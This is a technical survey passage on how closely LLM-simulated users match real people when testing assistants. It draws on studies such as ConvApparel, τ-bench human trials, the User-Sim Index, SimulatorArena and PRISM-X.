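Comparing simulated and real conversations only in aggregate can miss differences in which users do what. For example, a simulator could write the right share of short commands but put them in the wrong conversations.

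### Differences between domains

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compare named behaviours instead of clusters, which makes the results easier to interpret. They collected about 1,000 real conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, covering 16 domains from cybersecurity to song writing. They compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal information, knowledge and errors.

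The simulators were UserLM-8b and three prompted models. Each prompted model played either "a human user" or a persona written for the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. To compare categories such as feedback, the researchers used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. In the invented example above, simulator A's distance is half of 40 + 0 + 40, or 40.

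| | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted users praised the assistant more than people did and told it more about their relationships, their past and their plans. They shared even more personal information when given a persona written for the task, probably because the model worked the persona's details into its messages. An assistant tested with such users gets context that real people often leave out.

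UserLM-8b came closest overall, though it again had the advantage of having been trained on WildChat. Its low word count is partly due to the usual 25-word limit on its messages.

But UserLM-8b was poor at varying its behaviour between domains. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM-8b didn't reproduce this. Across domains, the emotions it expressed had an average correlation of 0.47 with those of real users, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with task personas.

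Some faults appeared only in particular domains. Job applicants mostly asked the assistant to write or revise something, whereas GPT-4o mini, playing the user, asked how to do it. A developer who tested a résumé assistant with this simulator would be testing its advice, when customers want a finished résumé. UserLM-8b left out the past clients and coworkers that real job applicants mentioned.

### Detectors

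A detector trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. Google Research trained one on 3,549 simulated conversations and the 4,146 real ones in ConvApparel, its collection of conversations between people and an assistant that recommends clothes. The simulated users were a prompted model, a model shown three similar real conversations before each message, and a model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

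The detector, trained to tell simulated users from real ones, was right 99 percent of the time on conversations it had not seen. On average it gave simulated users a 0.4 percent chance of being human, and even the fine-tuned simulator did no better. The same kind of model without this training was right only 57 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Fooling an untrained LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a simulator resembles real users.

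A detector's accuracy also depends heavily on which simulators it was trained on. A detector trained only on the prompted simulator classified 96 percent of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator correctly identified 96 percent of the prompted simulator's conversations as simulated. This is also why adversarial training has to keep updating its detector.

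A simulator can fail a strict detector without having a serious flaw. A simple program that only counted words and pairs of words correctly told simulated conversations from real ones 92 percent of the time. Word choice can reveal a simulated shopper, even one that accepts and rejects the same shoes as a real shopper would.

### Changing the assistant

ConvApparel was designed for a more demanding test. Its 897 participants shopped for items such as shoes and coats as if for themselves. Without telling them, the software randomly sent 80 percent of the tasks to a helpful recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of shoppers were comparable. The bad recommender had a weakened search and was prompted to misread keywords slightly, dwell on minor details and add fun facts. For example, when asked for black heels for a wedding, it offered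 a supposed fact about brides who wear black shoes.

After each conversation, participants reviewed it turn by turn and marked how they had felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration averaged 0.06 with the good one and 0.16 with the bad one.

These ratings also suggest that outsiders are poor at judging how satisfied a user is. An LLM judge's estimates of satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with the participants' own ratings, and estimates by other people who read the conversations had a correlation of 0.16. The judge and these readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. Many studies validate an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, but when they are rating a user's feelings, such agreement may mean only that the judge and the raters make the same guesses.

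In the main test, which Google Research calls counterfactual validation, the researchers trained the simulators only on conversations with the good recommender, then ran them with the bad one and compared them with the people who had used it. The table shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30 percent of real conversations but only 10 percent of simulated ones have ended by the second turn, and that is the widest gap, the statistic is 0.20.

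| Behaviour with the bad recommender | Prompted | Shown similar conversations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

For comparison, two groups of real people using the good recommender differed by less than 0.10 on every measure. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad recommender. The other two simulators had never seen a conversation with the bad recommender, but they became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The researchers also reversed the test for the simulator that sees similar conversations, giving it examples from the bad recommender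 and testing it with the good one. It was closer to people than the prompted simulator on 9 of 11 measures.

This is stronger evidence than resemblance because a simulator can match the logs for the wrong reason. Suppose real shoppers accept 60 percent of an old assistant's recommendations. Two simulators also accept 60 percent, but one chooses the items that suit the shopper it simulates, while the other accepts items at that rate regardless of what they are. If a new assistant makes worse recommendations, only the first simulator will accept fewer of them, so a developer who relies on the second won't learn that the new assistant is worse. The simulated customers in *Controllable User Simulation* had this fault, as they bought at the old rate however good the recommendation was.

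The test requires random assignment. If hard-to-please shoppers had been more likely to get the bad recommender, some rejections would have been due to the shoppers rather than the recommender.

The test also shows that a simulator can be recognisable without reacting badly. The detector identified nearly all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, yet that simulator adapted fairly well to the bad recommender.

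The evidence comes from one bad recommender in one kind of shop. Google Research also told participants they were using an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, so they may have been more patient than ordinary customers. The statistics compare how simulated and real shoppers behaved with the bad recommender. A direct measure of effect fidelity would compare how much each group's behaviour changed between the good recommender and the bad one.

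A simulator fine-tuned on conversations with both recommenders matched people's behaviour with the bad one less well than a simulator fine-tuned only on conversations with the good one. The statistic for the number of turns was 0.67 for the first simulator and 0.44 for the second. More relevant data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so some of these differences may be noise from training.

### Looking human and getting the same result

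In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested whether an assistant succeeds and fails with the most human-looking simulators as it does with people. They used 483 real conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 61 percent of them.

The researchers' own method, calibrated user embeddings (CUE), compresses the user's behaviour and style in a conversation into 1,024 numbers. A small language model turns the numbers into instructions for a prompted simulator, which also gets eight examples from similar conversations. A developer can encode a real conversation to imitate its user, or generate new numbers to create a new user. The training data contained no information about whether the assistant had succeeded.

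An LLM judge saw one real and one simulated conversation and had to pick the real one. In the table, 0 means that the judge was right half the time, as it would be by guessing, and 0.5 means that it was always right. The error is the difference, in percentage points, between the success rate with simulated users and the 61 percent success rate with people.

| Persona for the simulator | GPT-5.4 mini: judge | GPT-5.4 mini: error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: error |
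|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 9 | 0.38 | 21 |
| PPol | 0.09 | 22 | 0.17 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 | 0.32 | 32 |
| CUE | 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 12 |

PPol searches for personas that make a simulator behave like real users. With GPT-5.4 mini, its users were the hardest to recognise as simulated, but the success rate measured with them was off by 22 points. A plain simulator that the judge recognised almost every time was off by only 9 points. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make a simulated customer look more human but also change how cooperative the customer is or how hard the task is.

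CUE did well on both measures with these two models, but with Llama 3.1 8B its error was 35 points, against 21 without a persona. CUE's personas in the table came from finished conversations, but look-ahead bias is unlikely to explain the results, because newly generated users gave almost the same errors, 10 and 12 points.

The same CUE model had mixed results outside customer service, on PRISM's casual conversations. Its simulated users were individually more believable than those of any other method, with 81 percent of their conversations closely matching the style of a real one. But they covered fewer of the real people, since only 69 percent of the real conversations had a close match among CUE's, compared with 78 percent for UserLM-8b and 80 percent for USP.

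In SimulatorArena's writing tasks, an LLM judge scored both the conversation and the finished document from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 mini as the simulator, the conversation scores differed from those of the matching real user by an average of 1.3 points for CUE and 1.4 for RealUserSim. Two people doing the same task differ by 0.9 to 1.5 points, so both simulators appeared to match the real user about as closely as a second person would. But checking only the conversations would have missed most of the difference between the two methods, because the document scores were off by 2.2 points for CUE and 5.8 for RealUserSim, compared with the same range of 0.9 to 1.5 between two people.

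## Whether test scores with simulated users match scores with people

A simulator that sounds human can still give an assistant the wrong test score. Researchers have checked this directly on τ-bench by having several hundred people take the simulator's place, while keeping the tasks, the assistant and the scoring program the same. The assistant scored higher with most prompted simulators than with people, but the size of the error depended on the simulator, the task and the kind of customer.

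### Success rates with people and with simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, which gave 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was the assistant both for these people and for 31 language models playing the customer. Of the 31 models, 27 were general-purpose models given a prompt, and four were fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human.

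The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with users simulated by most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent, and lower with users simulated by any of the four fine-tuned models. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the fine-tuned models' trouble following the long instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour.

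One task, returning an air purifier, shows how a simulator can make the assistant's job easier. When the assistant asked for a name, zip code and order number, the real participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, the participant tried again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight. Across all tasks, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

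Phan and colleagues report a larger gap on the same benchmark. Their assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time with three leading models prompted to play the user. With two small models not trained to simulate users, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, it succeeded less often than with people, at about 48 and 49 percent. With every simulator built for the purpose, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people.

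Part of this larger gap may come from a difference in assistants. The human results match those of Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2, but Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the assistant. If the human conversations come from the earlier study, a better assistant would have raised the simulated scores even if the simulated customers were perfectly realistic. In that case, a simulator that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 63.6 percent would be too difficult. The comparison between simulators doesn't have this problem, and it shows that changing the simulator can move an assistant's score by more than 35 points.

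### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller effect with older models. They kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation between runs with the same simulator was as high as 3.5 points, so chance may account for some of the nine-point spread.

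They then tested 18 of the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and took three tasks from each success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent). Each participant attempted four tasks.

The researchers compared the results with a measure called expected calibration error. Let $s_i^{human}$ and $s_i^{sim}$ be the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level $i$, and let $w_i$ be the share of human conversations at that level. Then

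$$ECE = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{human} - s_i^{sim}\big|.$$

Two levels had especially large errors. On the tasks where the assistant had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. With equal weights, the error over these two levels is

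$$\tfrac12\,|30.8 - 0| + \tfrac12\,|39.0 - 60| = 15.4 + 10.5 = 25.9.$$

Averaging the success rates would hide most of this error. Over the two levels, the simulated average is 30 percent and the human average is 34.9, a difference of only 4.9 points, because the simulated rate is too low at one level and too high at the other. Errors also partly cancel over all six levels. The simulated average there is 50 percent by design and the average for US participants was 45.2, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

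Some of the error at the hardest level arises because the researchers used the same five runs to set a task's difficulty and to measure the simulator's success on it. A task may fail all five runs partly by chance. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, tasks with five failures would have an average true rate of one in seven, or 14 percent. Nearly half of the 31-point gap could then appear even if people and the simulator behaved identically. By the same reasoning, tasks with three successes in five would average 57 percent, so this effect doesn't explain why people reached only 39 percent on them, though there were only three tasks at each level.

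Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting each task's difficulty from the average over all their simulators. They also compared one group of people with the others and found a calibration error of 8.1 points. Among prompted simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched this error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.6 points) and GPT-4o (9.6 points) came close. Prompted simulators therefore often inflate scores, but not always.

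### Different customers, one score

A benchmark with one simulator gives one score, but Seshadri and colleagues found that the assistant served some groups of people better than others. In the United States they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
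|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the gap was almost 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 members. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, they can't tell whether the assistant had difficulty with the dialect itself.

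The calibration errors for individual groups are less certain. Forty people doing four tasks each produce only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so random variation alone would create an error of several points even if the simulator matched the group perfectly.

Giving the simulator a national background did not reliably reduce its calibration error. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a typical Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian first name and a home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Asking the simulator to be less polite also reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others.

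### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine several comparisons with people into one number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

$$USI = \tfrac16\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - ECE) + Eval\big).$$

The first four parts compare behaviour. $D_1$ covers communication style, such as politeness and short messages. $D_2$ covers how much information the customer gives and how early, $D_3$ covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and $D_4$ covers anger, accusations and changes of plan. $ECE$ is the calibration error as a fraction. $Eval$ measures how closely the model's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings of the same conversations.

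Each behavioural part is an average over several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3 percent of people's. The politeness score is therefore $100 \times 30.6/64.3$, or about 48.

| Simulator | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | Calibration error | Index |
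|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of people compared with others | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
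| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was still almost 17 points below the human score. Communication style was the weakest component for most simulators. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

UserLM-8b scored lower than 21 of the 27 general-purpose models, although its developers had trained it on real users' messages. It put almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b had also learned from vague intents, which are very different from τ-bench's detailed instructions. Its low score shows that it is poorly suited to this kind of test, but doesn't show that it is bad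 at imitating someone chatting with an assistant.

The index is a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants accurate test scores, because calibration makes up only a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators but one of the lowest indexes, while GPT-5.1 ranked near the top with twice Claude's error. The behavioural parts of the index also rely on word lists and simple text patterns. For example, $D_4$ counts words that express irritation in any message, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

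Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by prompting GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt on one model, but it shows that making a simulator less polite and less forthcoming doesn't necessarily bring the test score closer to the human one.

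### Ratings of the assistant

A simulator that also rates the assistant can introduce another error. After each conversation, participants answered questions about the result, the assistant's efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings for human-likeness were 1.11 points higher than the participants' on a scale with a range of two points, and its overall ratings were higher by 18 percent of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

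The interface may have contributed to the gap in human-likeness. It showed some of the assistant's intermediate reasoning and tool use, and some participants complained that this made the replies seem wordy.

People's opinions also differed from τ-bench's own score. Participants judged that 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0 were successful, and that 33 percent of those that scored 1 were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for both scores. The database check may still be correct, because a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied although the assistant has exchanged the wrong item. But a developer would learn little about whether customers liked the service, even from a simulator that reproduced the benchmark's human success rate exactly.

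### When rankings survive

A developer choosing between two assistants needs to know only which one is better. The τ-bench studies can't establish whether testing with simulated users identifies the better one, because each study tested a single assistant with people. *SimulatorArena* covers nine assistants and 909 conversations with 107 people. In each conversation, a person worked with one assistant on a maths problem or a document and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played that person with the same assistant and task, and a GPT-4o judge rated the assistant.

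The researchers tested simulators with and without a profile of the real user. The profile that worked best for maths described how the user interacted, for example how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, it also included what the user wanted and how they wrote. The table shows the rank correlation between the simulated and human ratings, where 1 means the same order:

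| What the ratings compare | Maths, no profile | Maths, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups, by assistant and type of task | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| The nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The improvement in the middle row is the main evidence that profiles help, but it may be somewhat overstated. Each profile came from the conversation being recreated, so a note that the user was frustrated may reveal that the assistant performed badly.

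The last row shows that simulators reproduce people's ranking of the assistants better when the assistants differ more. People's average ratings of the maths tutors ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, and even the simulator without a profile put the tutors in nearly the right order. Seven of the nine writing assistants had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. With 51 conversations each, people's ranking of those seven is largely due to chance, so no simulator could be expected to reproduce it. Simulated and real users agreed that the other two, both small Phi-3 models, were worse.

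Simulated users can rank assistants in the same order as people do but give them different scores. In a later test with profile-based simulators and a fixed set of problems, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B received average ratings of 8.6, 8.1 and 6.5 as maths tutors. People had given them 7.6, 7.2 and 6.7. The share of correct final answers matched less well. People who worked with Phi-3 medium got 79 percent right, the highest figure for any of the nine tutors, while simulated students got 51 percent right with it, one of the lowest. The human figure comes from only 33 conversations, and the two groups did not work on the same set of problems.

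Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give a formula for LLM judges that helps explain when rankings survive. Suppose a judge marks a share $T$ of real successes and a share $F$ of real failures as successes. An assistant with a true success rate $p$ then has an expected score of

$$y = F + (T - F)\,p.$$

If $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.4, assistants with true rates of 60 and 50 percent score 70 and 65. Both scores are too high and the gap is halved, but the assistants are still ranked correctly. If $T$ and $F$ are equal, the score contains no information about the assistant. A set of judges at Meta, where Luo and Gao work, came close to this. The judges had been in use for more than a year when their first audit found that $T - F$ was −0.02 for detecting failures that were the assistant's fault. After repeated audits and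 revisions, the difference rose to 0.55.

The same arithmetic applies to a simulator that turns some human failures into successes, but the ranking is sure to hold only if $T$ and $F$ are the same for both assistants. Suppose the better assistant asks for missing details and the worse one doesn't. A simulator that volunteers every detail turns more of the worse assistant's failures into successes, so $F$ for that assistant might be 0.6. Its score is then $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 75 percent, which is higher than the better assistant's 70 percent.

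A simulator can also be so easy to satisfy that it hides a real difference between assistants. Suh and colleagues' prompted simulator, for example, could not distinguish two assistants that people could tell apart. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the assistants differ widely in skill but behave similarly towards the user, and least reliable when they differ in things simulators get wrong, such as how well an assistant draws out information or deals with an impatient customer.

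Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants on a broad set of tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the assistants rank in the same order. A small set can confirm only large differences. With 100 human conversations per assistant and success rates near 60 percent, the difference between two assistants' success rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

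### The participants were also playing a role

In both τ-bench studies, the human participants were paid to act out written instructions and had no real order or refund at stake. One could object that the studies compare simulated users with people playing a role, and so provide little evidence about people with a problem of their own.

The causes of failure give this objection some support. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with the simulator. They see misunderstandings and partial compliance as natural for people in conversation. But some instructions are hard to act out. In one task, the customer has only $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more. The customer should ask about splitting the payment, then cancelling the most expensive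 item, then switching everything to cheaper versions, and finally cancelling the order. A participant can cause a failure by forgetting one of these steps, which wouldn't happen with a real customer, who would decide what to ask as they went along.

Role-play could also make participants easier to serve than real customers, because participants are paid to finish, while a real customer can give up and phone the shop. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as good role-play, which may have removed some careless or unusual behaviour. The 63.6 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the assistant would succeed with a shop's customers, and it is unclear whether it is too high or too low.

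The objection is weaker against the comparison itself, because people and simulators received the same task and people handled it differently. SimulatorArena also gave its participants more freedom, letting them choose their own maths problem or document topic and make notes before starting. In maths tutoring, its simulator without a profile still wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people, so assigned roles don't fully explain the simulator's wordiness. None of these studies involved real purchases, where a customer has something to lose.

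### Replaying logged messages instead

Developers can avoid simulators by sending a new assistant the messages that a real user typed, in the same order. This preserves the user's wording, typing errors and requests, and gives every assistant identical input.

Replaying logged customer messages works only if the new assistant's replies resemble the old ones. Luo and Gao point out that answers such as "yes", "that one" or "how?" can stop making sense when the assistant asks a different question. Suppose the old assistant asked whether to refund the customer's card, and the customer wrote "yes". If the new assistant asks whether to cancel the whole order, the replayed "yes" cancels it, although the customer never agreed to that. Replay can also hide a fault in the new assistant. If the next logged message contains the order number, the assistant receives it even if it did not ask for it.

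Replay therefore favours assistants that behave like the one in the log, and the problem grows as the conversation gets longer. If each new reply has an 80 percent chance of being close enough for the next logged message to fit, all five follow-up messages in a six-message conversation will fit only 33 percent of the time. Tests such as WildBench avoid this by scoring only one new reply, but they can't show whether a clarifying question would have helped later.

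Luo and Gao use a method between replay and free simulation. Software first extracts from the log what the user wanted and the answers they gave. A language model then plays the user under strict rules. It answers a question only if the extracted information contains the answer, raises the remaining requests one at a time, and keeps the original wording wherever it still fits. It must express every request in the log and add none. If personal details have been removed from the log, a user profile supplies invented ones so the simulated user can still pass an identity check.

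Before developers trust a simulated user, they check that it preserves the requests, writes understandable messages and gives stable results. To test stability, they run it repeatedly with an unchanged assistant. If the share of resolved conversations varies noticeably between runs, the simulated user is adding noise that a developer could mistake for a change in the assistant. They don't rely only on whether people prefer the simulated conversation, because a simulated user that sounds natural may have left out a request.

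This method keeps the task the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulated user will react realistically to the new assistant. The list of requests comes from the whole logged conversation, which again allows look-ahead bias. The simulated user also continues until it has raised every request, so the test can't show that a bad assistant would have made the customer leave. Luo and Gao acknowledge that their simulated users are not equivalent to real ones. The method is best suited to checking that a bug fix works and has broken nothing else, because most of the assistant's replies should then stay close to those in the log.

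## Whether simulated users share the preferences of the people they represent

A personalised assistant gives people different answers because their preferences differ. A simulated user can test personalisation only if its preferences match those of the person it represents; matching people's preferences on average isn't enough. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked for this match in *PRISM-X* by running the same experiment on people and on simulated versions of them.

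### What the people preferred

Kirk and colleagues went back to the participants of PRISM two years after the original study, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part again. Each talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama 3.1:

- The original assistant was the 8-billion-parameter model as Meta released it.
- The prompted assistant had a description of the participant in its prompt. Half the versions of it used the 8-billion-parameter model and half the 70-billion-parameter one.
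- The pooled assistant was the original one after DPO on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- The personalised assistant learned from the same preferences, but it also learned ten vectors for each participant, which it reads before the conversation as if they were words.

Participants completed four rounds, one on any subject, one on something they valued, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message to four assistants, picked the best reply and talked to all four for at least two minutes. Then they ranked the assistants and rated them from 0 to 100.

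| Assistant | Picked after the first reply | Estimated chance of first place after the conversation | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 31% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 30% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 22% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 17% | −3.6 |

People liked both fine-tuned assistants better than the original, but the one trained on each person's own preferences scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on pooled preferences. People liked the assistant less when the description was in its prompt, largely because it then wrote the shortest replies. Larger commercial models may use such descriptions better.

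### The same experiment with simulated people

GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their account of how they wanted an AI to behave, and their description of their values. The accounts were two years old, but 92 percent of participants agreed that theirs still reflected what they wanted, so outdated profiles are unlikely to explain much of the results below.

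In the easier condition, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the harder condition, it received only the instruction about the topic, held its own conversations with the four assistants for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked the assistants. This is closer to how developers use simulators, since they usually have no real conversations with the assistant they want to test.

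Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which counts pairs. Four assistants form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}.$$

Suppose a person ranks four assistants A, B, C, D and the simulated user ranks them B, A, D, C. They disagree on the order of two pairs (A and B, C and D) and agree on the other four, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

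As a ceiling, the researchers compared each person with themselves by turning their 0–100 ratings into a ranking and checking it against the ranking they had given in the same trial. The results cover 1,855 trials with 497 participants:

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
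| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that the simulated user put 61 percent of the pairs in the same order as the person, and a τ of 0.11 means 56 percent. Random ordering would match on about 50 percent.

The ceiling of 0.57 is fair for the first condition but too high for the second, where the simulated user judged different conversations from the person's. A person who talked to the same four assistants about something else might also rank them differently. Ratings vary even when the task and assistant are the same. In *SimulatorArena*, the two people in each of 34 pairs worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 56 percent of the pairs their ratings of it were more than a point apart on a ten-point scale. However, when Kirk and colleagues gave the simulated user the person's real opening message,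 τ stayed at about 0.1.

### Why the averages matched anyway

On average, the simulated users' preferences closely matched people's. The researchers used all the rankings from each group to estimate each assistant's strength, meaning its chance of coming first. The correlation between the strengths estimated from simulated users and those estimated from people was 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second.

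Simulated users can match people's average preferences while often disagreeing with the individuals they represent. Suppose 60 percent of people and 60 percent of simulated users prefer assistant X to assistant Y, but each simulated user's preference is independent of that of the person they represent. The averages match, but a person and their simulated version agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 for both preferring X, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for both preferring Y).

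The PRISM-X results are close to this case. Suppose a "simulator" ignored the person and always ranked the assistants in the order people preferred on average (personalised, pooled, original, prompted). Based on the win rates Kirk and colleagues estimated for each pair of assistants, it would order about 59 percent of pairs correctly (τ of about 0.18) and name the person's favourite about 31 percent of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did worse than this on τ and about the same at naming the favourite. It did somewhat better when it read the person's conversations, but it may have been responding to which replies were good rather than to what that person likes. Giving it a stranger's profile with the same conversations would distinguish between these explanations. A developer couldn't use the fixed ranking in practice because it comes from the human results.

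The correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 are also less impressive than they look because they come from only four assistants, two of which people clearly preferred to the other two. An evaluator that could only tell the two fine-tuned assistants from the other two, and gave each fine-tuned assistant a strength of 0.28 and each of the others 0.22, would have a correlation of 0.95 with people. The simulated users who received the real opening messages also reached 0.95, although they ranked the original and prompted assistants in the wrong order.

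The two pairs may also have been easy to tell apart, because the fine-tuned assistants wrote longer replies, and people and simulated users favoured length to about the same degree. Controlling for length considerably reduced the fine-tuned assistants' advantage with people.

The most important comparison for personalisation is between the personalised and pooled assistants. People slightly preferred the personalised assistant, which won about 51 percent of the time, while the simulated users who read the real conversations preferred the pooled one. This reversal isn't a serious error in itself because the human difference was so small, but it means a simulated test would be a poor way to find out whether a small gain from personalisation is real.

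### A preference for whatever comes first

Some of the individual disagreement arises because the simulated users favoured the assistant in the first position, even though the prompt instructed GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking. The software shuffled the assistants, so each position should have held the favourite about 25 percent of the time. For people, the share ranged from 23 to 29 percent. Simulated users who had held their own conversations ranked the assistant in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2 percent of the time. When they read the real conversations instead, the figures were 33.8 and 15.0 percent.

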